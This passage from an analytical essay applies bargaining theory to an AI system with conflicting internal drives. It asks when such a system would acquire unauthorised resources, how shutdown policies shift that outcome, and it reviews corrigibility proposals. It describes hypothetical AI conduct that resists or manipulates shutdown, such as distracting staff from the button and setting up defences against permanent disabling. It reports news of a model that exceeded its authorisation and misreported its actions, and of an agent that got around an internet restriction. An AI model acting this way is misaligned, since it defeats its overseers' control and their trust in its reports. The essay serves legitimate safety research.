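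Newberry and Ord reach a similar arrangement through voting. In proportional chances voting, each delegate in the moral parliament casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates make no deals, each votes for its favourite, and the result is random dictatorship. Newberry and Ord avoid that name for their rule because delegates negotiate first and may vote for a compromise. Even a large majority has a reason to make concessions, since a small minority's votes could still decide the outcome.

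To prevent an option with very little support from winning by luck, they also suggest returning to Bostrom's rule, in which the lottery guides only the bargaining and the option with the most votes wins. The delegates would have to be unaware of this, which is easy to stipulate because they are imaginary. In the example with odds of 40 per cent, the bargain is three-quarters acquisition and one-quarter compromise, so this rule would select acquisition every time. Similarly, if developers trained a language model with random word choice and then deployed it so that it always picked the most probable word, its drives, if it had any, might have settled on odds that no longer applied.

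A deal made before a draw also has to hold once the result is known. Suppose a hundred delegates, split evenly between the two drives, agree to vote for acquisition, which gives the drives 10 and 6. If the expansive drive's delegates secretly vote for seizing alone, it gets an average of 12 and the careful drive gets 3. If only the careful drive's delegates defect, the averages are 6 and 7.5. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they return to (8, 4.5). Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that contracts are binding. In a trained network, training would have to take the place of the contract by making the system carry out the shared plan even when the tendency in control favoured another one.

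## External shutdown as the disagreement point

Under every baseline so far, the system keeps running when its drives fail to agree. People could also end the conflict by switching the system off, withdrawing it from use or retraining it.

The role of shutdown in the bargaining model depends on what triggers it. If operators shut the system down because it has stalled, shutdown is what the drives get without a deal, so it sets the disagreement point. If operators shut it down because they caught it opening unapproved accounts, the drives had reached a deal and shutdown is a failure of the agreed plan. The risk of shutdown then lowers the value of the acquisition plan but doesn't change the disagreement point. In the example, the threat of shutdown makes resource acquisition more likely if it applies to a stalled system and less likely if it applies to an acquisitive one.

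### Shutdown after a deadlock

Muthoo (1999), in *Risk of Breakdown*, describes a criminal and a corruptible policeman haggling over a bribe when an honest policeman turns up and reports the criminal. Similarly, an operator who notices a stalled system ends the bargaining without either drive having chosen that ending. Binmore and colleagues call this a breakdown, and if impatience plays no part, its payoffs set the disagreement point.

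If shutdown is worth 0 to both drives, the baseline is again (0, 0). Acquisition beat the compromise 60 to 48 from that baseline, so the system acquires resources for certain, whereas it chose the compromise for certain when routine work was the fallback. Losing that fallback hurts the careful drive more, because routine work was worth 7 to it and 3 to the expansive drive.

Operators will not notice every deadlock. Let π be the probability that a deadlock leads to shutdown, and suppose that otherwise the system goes on to its routine work. If s stands for 1 − π, the baseline is (3s, 7s) and the two products are

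Acquisition: (10 − 3s) × (6 − 7s) = 60 − 88s + 21s²

Compromise: (6 − 3s) × (8 − 7s) = 48 − 66s + 21s²

Acquisition has the larger product when 12 > 22s, which is when π is above 5/11, or about 45 per cent. A system that can randomise shifts towards acquisition more gradually as π rises. Its probability of acquisition is (11π − 1)/8 when π is between 1/11 and 9/11, 0 below that range and 1 above it.

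| Chance that deadlock leads to shutdown | Baseline (expansive / careful) | Better single plan | Chance of acquisition with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 / 7 | Compromise | 0% |
| 10% | 2.7 / 6.3 | Compromise | 1.25% |
| 20% | 2.4 / 5.6 | Compromise | 15% |
| 50% | 1.5 / 3.5 | Acquisition | 56% |
| 75% | 0.75 / 1.75 | Acquisition | 91% |
| 100% | 0 / 0 | Acquisition | 100% |

Many computing services stop any job that makes no progress for too long. This is a mild form of shutdown because the system starts again the next evening. The drives might value it about as much as paralysis. Withdrawing or retraining the system could be far worse for one drive than for the other.

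### Shutdown after a failed plan

Suppose acquisition succeeds with probability p, and operators otherwise catch the system and shut it down. Shutdown is still worth 0 to both drives and still follows every deadlock. Acquisition then gives the drives average payoffs of 10p and 6p, so its product is 60p². This exceeds the compromise's product of 48 only when p is greater than √0.8, or about 0.894. The compromise is therefore the better single plan if operators catch about 11 per cent of attempts or more.

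The expansive drive alone would prefer to attempt acquisition whenever p was above 0.6, because 10p would then exceed the 6 it gets from the compromise. Nash's rule requires a higher p because the careful drive loses even if the attempt succeeds, and loses more if it fails.

With lotteries, the system has some chance of attempting acquisition once p exceeds about 0.83, and it is certain to do so at about 0.97. This assumes that seizing resources alone carries the same risk of discovery. If p is 0.9, the probability of an attempt is 54 per cent.

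A company may shut systems down for both reasons. The table combines the two risks, so deadlock can lead either to shutdown or to routine work. It treats acquisition and the compromise each as a single plan and compares them.

| Chance that acquisition succeeds | Acquisition beats the compromise if deadlock leads to shutdown more often than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45% |
| 95% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 89% or less | Never |

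A modest detection rate can cancel most of the harm of a harsh policy on deadlock. Without detection, the same policy favors whichever drive loses less from being switched off.

### Which drive has more to lose

The drives need not value shutdown equally. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related point about agents with several goals. Self-preservation may help with one goal and conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences, so nobody can infer that an agent will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how much each one counts. In the example, the expansive drive loses all its future projects when the system is switched off. For the careful drive, being switched off may not seem much different from its favourite plan, which is to return the computing hours unused.

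The next table gives the Nash products when one drive or both value shutdown at −20 and every deadlock leads to it.

| Plan | Only the expansive drive dreads shutdown (−20, 0) | Only the careful drive dreads it (0, −20) | Both dread it (−20, −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize resources alone | 0 | **280** | 680 |
| Acquire resources and share | 180 | 260 | **780** |
| Modest compromise | **208** | 168 | 728 |
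| Careful drive's own plan | 198 | 58 | 638 |

When only the expansive drive has a strong aversion to shutdown, the system chooses the compromise, and no lottery improves on it. This holds as long as the expansive drive's utility from shutdown is between −26 and −10. Below −34, the system chooses the careful drive's preferred plan, as the far-baseline limit suggests.

If only the careful drive assigns shutdown a utility of −20, the best single plan is for the expansive drive to seize everything. The best lottery gives that plan a probability of about 92 per cent and shared acquisition the rest. At that utility, the careful drive prefers its worst plan for certain to its best plan with a shutdown risk above 31 per cent. The expansive drive can therefore extract almost everything, even though the careful drive favours restraint.

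*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) gives a simple model of the same pressure. Two players each choose how tough to be, and more toughness raises the risk that they both end up with nothing. Identical players split the pie equally, but a player who is more averse to risk gets less. The drives' utilities already reflect any aversion to risk, so a modeller who added a separate penalty for it would count it twice.

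Even a small risk of shutdown can make acquisition much more likely if shutdown is bad enough for the careful drive. Suppose a deadlock leads to shutdown 10 per cent of the time and to routine work otherwise. When shutdown is worth 0 to both drives, the chance of acquisition is 1.25 per cent. If it is worth −20 to the careful drive, the baseline becomes (2.7, 4.3) and the chance of acquisition rises to 51 per cent. If instead it is worth −20 to the expansive drive, the baseline is (0.7, 6.3) and the system is certain to compromise.

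The speed of the operators' response also matters. Binmore and colleagues give a formula that combines impatience with a risk of breakdown. Under this formula, a slower response moves the baseline closer to the value of an endless impasse, which is set at zero. Suppose shutdown is worth −20 to the expansive drive and 0 to the careful one, and both drives discount the future at a rate of 0.3 per hour. If operators take ten hours on average to act, the expansive drive's baseline is only −5, and acquisition has a higher Nash product than the compromise, 90 to 88. If they take a little over three hours, its baseline is −10, and the compromise has the higher product, 128 to 120. A faster response to deadlock favours restraint here, but only because shutdown is worse for the expansive drive than for the careful one.

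Operators also have to catch more attempts if the careful drive is the one with a negative value for shutdown. With a baseline of (0, −20), and the same shutdown after a failed attempt, seizing alone has a product of 280p². This exceeds the compromise's product until operators catch about 23 per cent of attempts, roughly twice the rate they needed when shutdown was worth 0 to both drives.

### What developers shut systems down for

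These results depend on whether developers withdraw systems for indecision or for unauthorised action. In a recent case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for further instructions, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

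Indecision was apparently a smaller problem. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the pause as a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

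The case fits a model in which shutdown is a risk of the acquisition plan. But it is only one decision, and shelving a product before release is different from switching off a system in use. Cases of indecision may also get less press coverage, since a model that kept stalling would make a poor product and a company could quietly retrain or cancel it.

Mint describes another incident that is closer to an actual shutdown. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Again, people intervened because a system had done something unauthorised. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and nothing in the account shows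 that it had conflicting drives.

Retraining could make deadlock worse for one drive than for the other. If a model gives up too easily and developers train it to persist, the training may weaken whatever tendency made it hold back. In the example, that tendency is probably the careful drive, so deadlock would hurt the careful drive more than the expansive one. The disagreement point would move towards (0, −20), which favours acquisition. But training might also teach the system to find the modest compromise sooner, and the bargaining model cannot show which effect would be larger.

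A shutdown policy can affect the bargain only if the system has encountered it, for example in its instructions or through training in which stalled runs ended early with poor scores. Withdrawing a model does not teach that model anything, but later models may learn about the withdrawal from news reports in their training data. For a system that has never encountered the policy in any form, the status quo or paralysis may be a better disagreement point for predicting its choices, even if operators would switch it off in a deadlock.

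### Drives that prefer shutdown

Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the careful drive. None of the four plans gives it more than 9, so no plan or lottery is admissible if deadlock always leads to shutdown. The system therefore stalls, and the operators switch it off.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would make such a system useful by putting barriers between it and shutdown. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe, and the system gets access in exchange for completing tasks. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the button would also act as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

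Their proposal concerns a system with one goal, but barriers would also help with the two drives. If stalling usually led back to routine work, the careful drive would have a reason to bargain. With shutdown worth 10 to the careful drive and 0 to the expansive one, both can gain from a deal if deadlock leads to shutdown less than two-thirds of the time. At 50 per cent, the baseline is worth 1.5 to the expansive drive and 8.5 to the careful one, and the Nash solution gives an 81 per cent chance of the careful drive's own plan and a 19 per cent chance of the compromise.

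A drive that prefers shutdown can also undermine the penalty for unauthorised action. If acquisition succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to shutdown, it gives this careful drive an average of

6p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 4p

That is more than the 8 it gets from the compromise whenever p is below 0.5. The plan's payoff to this drive rises with the chance that operators catch the system, because the payoff is highest when the system is caught. Goldstein and Robinson discuss a similar objection, that a shutdown-seeking system might manipulate people into switching it off, and argue that it is less serious than it looks.

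They also distinguish permanent shutdown from temporary shutdown. A system that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against being disabled permanently. They consider this especially pressing if the system also had a secondary goal, such as making paperclips. An expansive drive would be such a goal. The careful drive might accept these defences in exchange for a shutdown, so a settlement that looked obedient could include preparations for the system's return.

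### A subagent that wants shutdown

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell try to use bargaining to make an AI accept shutdown. They imagine an AI made of two subagents, which are separate decision-makers inside one system. The task subagent wants the AI to do its job, and the shutdown subagent wants it to shut down properly when people press a button. The AI acts once, people either press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. Each subagent can veto any action, and a veto makes the AI take a default action, which is the disagreement point.

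The task subagent also plans as if something outside the world will leave the button unpressed, whatever the AI does, while the shutdown subagent plans as if it will press the button. Each is therefore willing to give up control in the case it treats as impossible, so they agree that the shutdown subagent takes over after a press and the task subagent stays in charge otherwise. Before the button's state is known, every action has to be at least as good as the default for both subagents. For example, the task subagent could not build a successor that resisted shutdown, because the shutdown subagent would presumably do worse than under the default and would veto it.

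Wentworth and Lorell recognise that the default is hard to choose. If it were doing nothing, the obvious safe option, a shutdown subagent that liked doing nothing best would veto everything else, just as the careful drive blocked every plan when it preferred shutdown. One reader suggested adding another action in which the AI does nothing and the shutdown subagent gets an extra unit of reward. The default would then no longer be the subagent's best outcome, so it would have a reason to bargain.

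They also wanted the task subagent to have most of the bargaining power, but did not explain how. A reader objected that equal vetoes make it hard to give one side more power, since either subagent could threaten to block everything unless it got an equal share. Nash's rule can represent unequal power with weights, but this works only if the parties follow the rule. A subagent that commits in advance to a hard demand is instead playing the kind of threat game described earlier.

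Another reader worried that the shutdown subagent might veto long-term investments, such as an action that loses one unit now and returns ten in every later period. The shutdown subagent expects the button to be pressed almost at once, so it counts the loss and none of the returns. The reply was that the two subagents have different utility functions, so a loss for the task subagent need not be a loss for the shutdown subagent. That seems right for this example, but it means that the details of the shutdown subagent's utility function determine how much useful work the AI can do.

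Vetoes also become a bigger problem as the number of subagents grows. One reader pointed out that controlling an AI's behaviour in detail would take an enormous number of subagents, so even a small chance of a veto from each would make some veto almost certain. If each of 100 subagents independently had a 2 per cent chance of vetoing an action, at least one would block it 87 per cent of the time. The AI would then spend most of its time at the disagreement point.

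### The motive to influence the button

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) tests a version of the idea that uses Nash's rule but leaves out the unusual assumptions about the button. In this version, the AI maximises the expected product of the two subagents' utilities, which amounts to a disagreement point of zero for both.

For example, suppose the task subagent gets 0.9 if the AI keeps working and 0.4 if it shuts down halfway. The shutdown subagent gets 1 if the AI shuts down after someone presses the button, 0 if it ignores the press, and a constant k if nobody presses the button. After a press, the product of the two payoffs is 0.9 × 0 = 0 if the AI ignores it and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if the AI obeys, so the AI obeys.

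The trouble comes before anyone reaches for the button. If k is 1, the product is 0.9 without a press and 0.4 with one, so the AI does better if nobody presses. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a press, which gives an expected product of 0.75. The AI could distract the staff, which would lower the task subagent's utility by 0.05 in either case but reduce the chance of a press to 10 per cent. The expected product would rise to

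0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.80

The AI would therefore distract the staff, even though this makes its work worse. If k were 0.4 instead, the product without a press would be 0.36, and the AI would have a motive to get the button pressed. The AI has neither motive only if k is exactly 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and this value changes with the task. A.H. takes this three-way problem from earlier work by Soares and colleagues and concludes that a Nash bargain of this form does not solve it.

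Strictly, Nash's rule multiplies each party's average utility instead of averaging the products. This makes no difference when k is 1, because an obedient AI then gives the shutdown subagent a utility of 1 whether or not anyone presses the button. A bargain made before the button is pressed would therefore also favour distracting the staff.

In a comment on the post, Wentworth replied that the assumptions about the button are the main missing piece. In this example, they do remove the motive to distract the staff, because neither subagent gains from it. The task subagent assumes there will be no press, so distracting the staff only reduces its utility from 0.9 to 0.85. The shutdown subagent assumes there will be a press and gets a utility of 1 whether or not the staff are distracted.

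But the AI then acts on false assumptions. It would bet that the button's state is independent of whether a person presses it, and readers of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* noted that the AI could lose money to anyone who knew better. Wentworth and Lorell also concede that the AI would not actively protect the button or the people who use it. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, but both treat its state as fixed from outside, so neither has a reason to make sure a person can still reach it.

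Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a close relative of this proposal called causal indifference. A single agent adds two expected utilities, one for the task, calculated as if people had told it to continue, and one for shutdown, calculated as if they had told it to stop. Such an agent avoids creating subagents that would resist correction. The result also needs the assumption that humans are vigilant, which roughly means that they will ask for shutdown when they should.

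*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five utility functions in strict order instead of having them bargain. Deference to people and access to the off switch come before truthfulness, low impact and the task, so a large gain on the task cannot make up for even a small loss of access to the switch. Under Nash's rule, a careful drive with a poor fallback can end up accepting almost any agreement.

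Agents can have a motive to influence the shutdown button even without bargaining among drives. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press, even when they must give something up to do so. In later work described by Thorstad, researchers therefore train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple grid game, one such agent could press a button that extended its run from two steps to five and gave it time to collect more coins. It chose between the two lengths at random, and would do so even if the longer run offered far more coins. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. Vetoes among drives can leave similar gaps in a system's preferences. If trading option A for option B would make one drive worse off, and trading B for A would make another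 worse off, the system will make neither trade.

Researchers have observed some current models evading a shutdown script, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced this. He also argues that Thornley's result leaves out what an agent may learn from a shutdown request. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once told to. An AI system might likewise take a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be dangerous, or care about following the request for its own sake.

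In a divided system, a request could therefore change the drives' utilities as well as their baseline. Suppose the staff ask the system to stop, and this lowers the careful drive's utility for shared acquisition from 6 to 3. Shared acquisition leaves the Pareto frontier once that utility drops below 4, so Nash's rule would no longer select it, whatever the disagreement point. But the request might not make the system safe. If the careful drive still assigned shutdown a very low utility and the value of seizing alone stayed the same, the settlement could still give seizing alone a high probability.

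## Other decision rules and how much they depend on a baseline

Moving the disagreement point from routine work to shutdown changed the Nash solution from the modest compromise to shared acquisition. If this happened only because the Nash rule multiplies gains, a modeller could avoid it by using a different rule to settle conflicts between drives.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative to Nash's rule in 1975. Their rule compares what each party gains with the most it could have gained. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021) use it in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* to choose among designs with many conflicting objectives.

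To apply it, find the highest utility each drive could get from any admissible option or lottery. Call these b₁ and b₂. Together they form the ideal point, which is usually out of reach because the drives can't both have their best outcome. The rule picks the settlement on the Pareto frontier that gives both drives the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

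On a graph, this is where a straight line from the baseline to the ideal point crosses the frontier.

From the status quo, (3, 7), the expansive drive could get at most 8 without pushing the careful drive below 7, and the careful drive could get at most 8.75 without pushing the expansive drive below 3, so their maximum gains are 5 and 1.75. The line reaches the frontier at about (5.9, 8.0), where each drive gets 58 per cent of its maximum gain. From shutdown at (0, 0), the ideal point is (14, 9), and the settlement is about (9.6, 6.2), where each drive gets 69 per cent of its maximum gain.

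| Baseline | Nash solution | Chance of acquisition | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Chance of acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (3, 7) | 6 / 8 | 0% | 5.9 / 8.0 | 0% |
| Paralysis (1, 4) | 7.5 / 7.25 | 37.5% | 7.6 / 7.2 | 40% |
| Random dictatorship (8, 4.5) | 10 / 6 | 100% | 9.9 / 6.1 | 97% |
| Shutdown (0, 0) | 10 / 6 | 100% | 9.6 / 6.2 | 91% |

Switching rules changes the chance of acquisition by less than 10 percentage points in every row, while switching baselines can change it by more than 90. So Nash's rule is not the only one that is sensitive to the baseline. Binois and colleagues also write that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution "strongly depends" on the disagreement point.

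The ideal point can also be defined in more than one way. Garrido-Merchán counts only outcomes that leave no party below the baseline, as in the table, but Binois and colleagues use the best value each objective could reach in any outcome. With their definition, the ideal point for the status quo is (14, 9) instead of (8, 8.75), and the settlement includes a 17 per cent chance of acquisition.

### Unchosen plans and common scales

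Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that removing options the parties didn't choose should not change the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report an old objection to this condition, that a party's highest attainable utility may affect its "levels of aspiration" and so what it will settle for. If shutdown is the baseline and the company makes it impossible to seize resources alone, the expansive drive's best outcome falls from 14 to 10. The chance of acquisition then falls from 91 to 46 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but stays at 100 per cent under Nash's.

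The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies restricted monotonicity instead of independence. Restricted monotonicity requires that if new options appear but each party's best possible outcome stays the same, neither party ends up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the system finds a better compromise, worth 7 to the expansive drive and 9 to the careful one. From a baseline of (0, 0), the Nash solution moves from (10, 6) to (8, 8), so the expansive drive loses 2 units even though the available options have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both drives slightly more than before.

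Garrido-Merchán mistakenly lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as not scale invariant. Multiplying the careful drive's utilities by ten multiplies both its gain and its largest possible gain by ten, so the ratio of the two is unchanged. Kaczmarek and colleagues also class the rule as scale invariant.

The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, so it needs a common scale for the drives as well as a baseline. With the status quo as the baseline, it gives the drives 4.4 and 8.4, with no chance of acquisition. With shutdown as the baseline, it gives each about 7.3, with a one-third chance of acquisition. Doubling all the careful drive's numbers would change the settlement from the shutdown baseline to an 87.5 per cent chance of acquisition and a 12.5 per cent chance of seizing alone.

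### Weighted sums

A modeller can do without a baseline by adding the drives' utilities instead of bargaining over gains. If the expansive drive has weight a and the careful drive has weight b, the sum of their weighted gains is

a(u₁ − d₁) + b(u₂ − d₂) = au₁ + bu₂ − (ad₁ + bd₂)

The last bracket is the same for every option, so the baseline cannot affect the ranking. The choice depends only on the ratio of the weights. With equal weights, the four plans score 14, 16, 14 and 11, so shared acquisition ranks first.

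| Careful drive's weight divided by expansive drive's | Plan with the largest sum |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Seize resources alone |
| 0.67 to 2 | Acquire resources and share |
| 2 to 4 | Modest compromise |
| Above 4 | Careful drive's own plan |

The weights are now the arbitrary choice instead of the baseline, and changing them can lead to any of the four plans. Binois and colleagues warn that choosing weights becomes more arbitrary, and its effects harder to understand, as the number of objectives grows.

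Choosing a baseline is in effect a way of choosing weights. Near the Nash solution, a small change in a drive's utility counts in inverse proportion to that drive's gain, so the solution also maximises a weighted sum in which each weight is one divided by the gain. From the status quo, the compromise gives the expansive drive a gain of 3 and the careful drive a gain of 1, so the careful drive has three times the expansive drive's weight. From shutdown, acquisition gives them gains of 10 and 6, so the careful drive has 1.67 times the expansive drive's weight.

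In moral philosophy, using the weighted sum is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for doing it, and the weights are a person's credences in the theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the rule to Jane's choice between deworming pills and soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good if spent on deworming, and 40 per cent in a theory on which soup kitchens are five times as good. If she spends d per cent of her money on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d. Under this rule, she should therefore give everything to deworming, even though she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is the wrong charity.

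That calculation makes the controversial assumption that a unit of choiceworthiness means the same on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast a theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden with one that only ranks outcomes as better or worse, and it is hard to see how these could share a scale. Learned drives have no obvious common scale either. A researcher who already knew each drive's utilities could infer the ratio of the weights from behaviour. For example, a system that chose the modest compromise would have a ratio between 2 and 4. But a system that always maximised the same weighted sum would have a single utility function, and "drives" would only be a way of describing its parts.

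The "my favourite theory" rule, under which a person follows whichever theory they find most credible, needs neither a baseline nor a common scale. Applied to drives, it means the system carries out the strongest drive's favourite plan and never compromises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the result depends on how one counts theories. If the careful drive has strength 0.6 and the expansive drive 0.4, the rule predicts that the system will return the hours. If a researcher instead describes the careful drive as two drives of strength 0.3 each, the rule predicts that the system will seize resources alone.

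### Anti-utopia baselines and terrible options

A modeller could instead derive the scale from the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash approach with a version of expected choiceworthiness that rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread, measured by the range or the standard deviation. Across the four plans, the expansive drive's utilities have a range of 12 and the careful drive's have a range of 9. Dividing each drive's utilities by their range gives the careful drive 1.33 times the expansive drive's weight, so acquisition has the highest total.

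A fifth plan, deleting the company's sales records, is worth 0 to the expansive drive and −50 to the careful drive. Neither drive would choose it, but adding it changes the ranges to 14 and 59. The careful drive's relative weight drops to 0.24, and the system seizes resources alone.

Nash's rule gives the same result when the baseline is the anti-utopia point, which lists each drive's worst available utility. The deletion plan moves that baseline from (2, 0) to (0, −50). The solution then changes from acquisition to seizing alone, which has a Nash product of 700, compared with 560 for acquisition. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is less extreme here and gives seizing alone a 61 per cent chance.

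Measuring the baseline only on the Pareto frontier prevents this, as it did for Abdullah's grant applications. Deleting the records is worse for both drives than returning the hours, so it is off the frontier and cannot lower the baseline. Measuring the spread of the utilities only on the frontier protects the weighted sum in the same way, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge the two approaches about equal in this respect. Binois and colleagues call the baseline measured on the frontier the nadir point and describe it as a standard choice for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

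The remedy does not help with options that are terrible for one drive and excellent for another. Seizing resources alone is on the frontier because no other plan gives the expansive drive as much. If access controls ruled it out, the careful drive's worst remaining utility would rise from 0 to 6. The Nash solution would then change from certain acquisition to certain compromise, even though the system would not have seized resources alone anyway. The weighted sum would also switch to the compromise, because the ranges would shrink to 8 and 3.

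### Bundled decisions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt base another objection on Jenny's choices between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to extinction-risk work and giving it to help homeless people. On her utilitarian theory, killing one is 1 unit better than letting two die, and funding extinction-risk work is 19 units better than helping homeless people. On her common-sense theory, killing one is 19 units worse and funding extinction-risk work is 1 unit worse.

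Under Nash's rule, Jenny should toss coins if she takes the decisions separately, but let two die and fund extinction-risk work if she takes them together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this troubling because nobody can plan a whole life as a single decision, and any smaller bundle seems arbitrary. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the theories share a scale and, on each theory, the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other. Letting two die is then 1 unit worse on one theory and 19 units better on the other, whether or not Jenny also considers the money.

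Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right bundle is whatever set of plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, but not on a complete plan for the rest of her life. They add that expected choiceworthiness has a similar problem when it rescales each theory's scores. In Jenny's case, rescaling each decision separately turns the 1 and the 19 into the same number, so the theories tie.

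For an AI system, the size of the bundle would depend on how the system works. A system that plans a whole night's jobs in advance might trade a concession on one job for a concession on another, while a system that settles each job as it arises could not. Someone predicting a system's behaviour would need to know both how far ahead it plans and what happens if its drives disagree.

### Coin tosses and the independence axiom

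The Nash rule is indifferent between splitting a donation and tossing a coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt attribute this to the kind of risk the rule avoids. The rule first averages over chance events to get one expected utility for each theory, then favours options that balance those averages.

Suppose a gamble has an even chance of giving two theories utilities of (2, 1) or (1, 2), and another act gives them (2, 1) for certain. The gamble gives each theory an average of 1.5, so from a baseline of (0, 0) its product is 2.25, compared with 2 for the certain act. The rule would rank the gamble just as highly if each theory faced an even chance of a wonderful or a disastrous outcome, provided the averages were still 1.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this undesirable, because such an act isn't safe on either theory.

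They mention a possible defence, which is that if many people in the same position toss coins, the money ends up divided across the group. They reply that this uses an answer about moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. The arithmetic still matters for a system that runs in many copies. If paralysis is the baseline and each copy randomises independently, about 375 of every 1,000 copies would acquire resources on a given night. A single plan with the same average utilities, such as opening one account with a strict spending limit, would be as good for the drives but could affect the company very differently.

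One suggestion from Kaczmarek and colleagues, like Bostrom's voting rule, removes the randomness by selecting whichever option the bargain makes most likely. With paralysis as the disagreement point, every copy would then choose the compromise. But this is an extra rule that a designer would add, and nothing in the bargaining would make a trained system follow it.

Nash's rule also breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. A lottery between two equally good options should therefore be no better than either. But acquisition and the compromise tied from a baseline of (0, 3), and an even lottery between them beat both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't consider this an objection in itself, since any real alternative to expected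 choiceworthiness has to break some axiom of expected utility theory.

### Fanaticism and the verdict on Nash's rule

The strongest reason to keep the bargaining approach is that it resists fanaticism when an unlikely theory's only advantage is the enormous stakes it claims. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, even a tiny credence in insect suffering could lead her to devote nearly all her time and money to preventing it.

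The same could happen with drives. Suppose the expansive drive has a weight of 0.01 and the careful drive 0.99, but the expansive drive's utilities are multiplied by a thousand. In a weighted sum, the expansive drive now counts about ten times as much as the careful one, and the system seizes resources alone. Nash's rule with the same weights and a baseline of (0, 0) selects the careful drive's own plan, because the multiplication doesn't change its choice.

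Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this as a virtue of bargaining, but their demonstration covers only changes of scale, and a strong drive with a bad enough baseline can still lose to a weak one. Resisting fanaticism also has a drawback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any rule that avoids fanaticism must be too timid, because it will refuse a slightly smaller chance of success even for an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff. They add that sensitivity to high stakes is sometimes welcome, as when someone almost certain of consequentialism still hesitates to kill for a modest benefit.

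Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness in their preprint, mainly because of the bundling and coin-toss objections, but they softened that verdict in the journal version. They named fanaticism as the most plausible reason to resist expected choiceworthiness.

None of these objections counts against Nash's rule as a prediction, but the one about bundling suggests a test. If a system followed Nash's rule, its choices should change when it decided two tasks together instead of separately. If it maximised a fixed weighted sum, they would change only if the value of one task depended on the other.

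## The argument that divided drives will seek resources

Conflicting drives might still agree on one thing. Extra money or computing power is useful for many purposes, so each drive might accept a plan to acquire it in return for a share. An argument that divided AI systems will therefore seek resources needs four premises:

1. The system has lasting, separate drives that settle their conflicts through something like a bargain.
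2. Every drive has a use for extra resources.
3. The drives settle on efficient joint plans, so they don't pass up a deal that would benefit them all.
4. Any drive that objects to acquiring the resources would do badly if the drives reached no agreement.

The last premise is needed because a drive can have a use for resources and still object to how the system gets them, just as a person can want money without wanting to steal it.

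### Whether the drives are lasting and separate

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that a network could learn several goals during training, some that match what people want and some that don't. They compare this to a person with conflicting psychological drives, but don't say how conflicts between the goals would be resolved.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes two ways an AI system could compromise between two goals. In a weighted compromise, the system trades the goals off against each other in every situation. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and the other the rest of the time. Kokotajlo's example of an if-else compromise is a company that maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby. A company with a weighted compromise would donate part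 of its profits to disaster relief every year.

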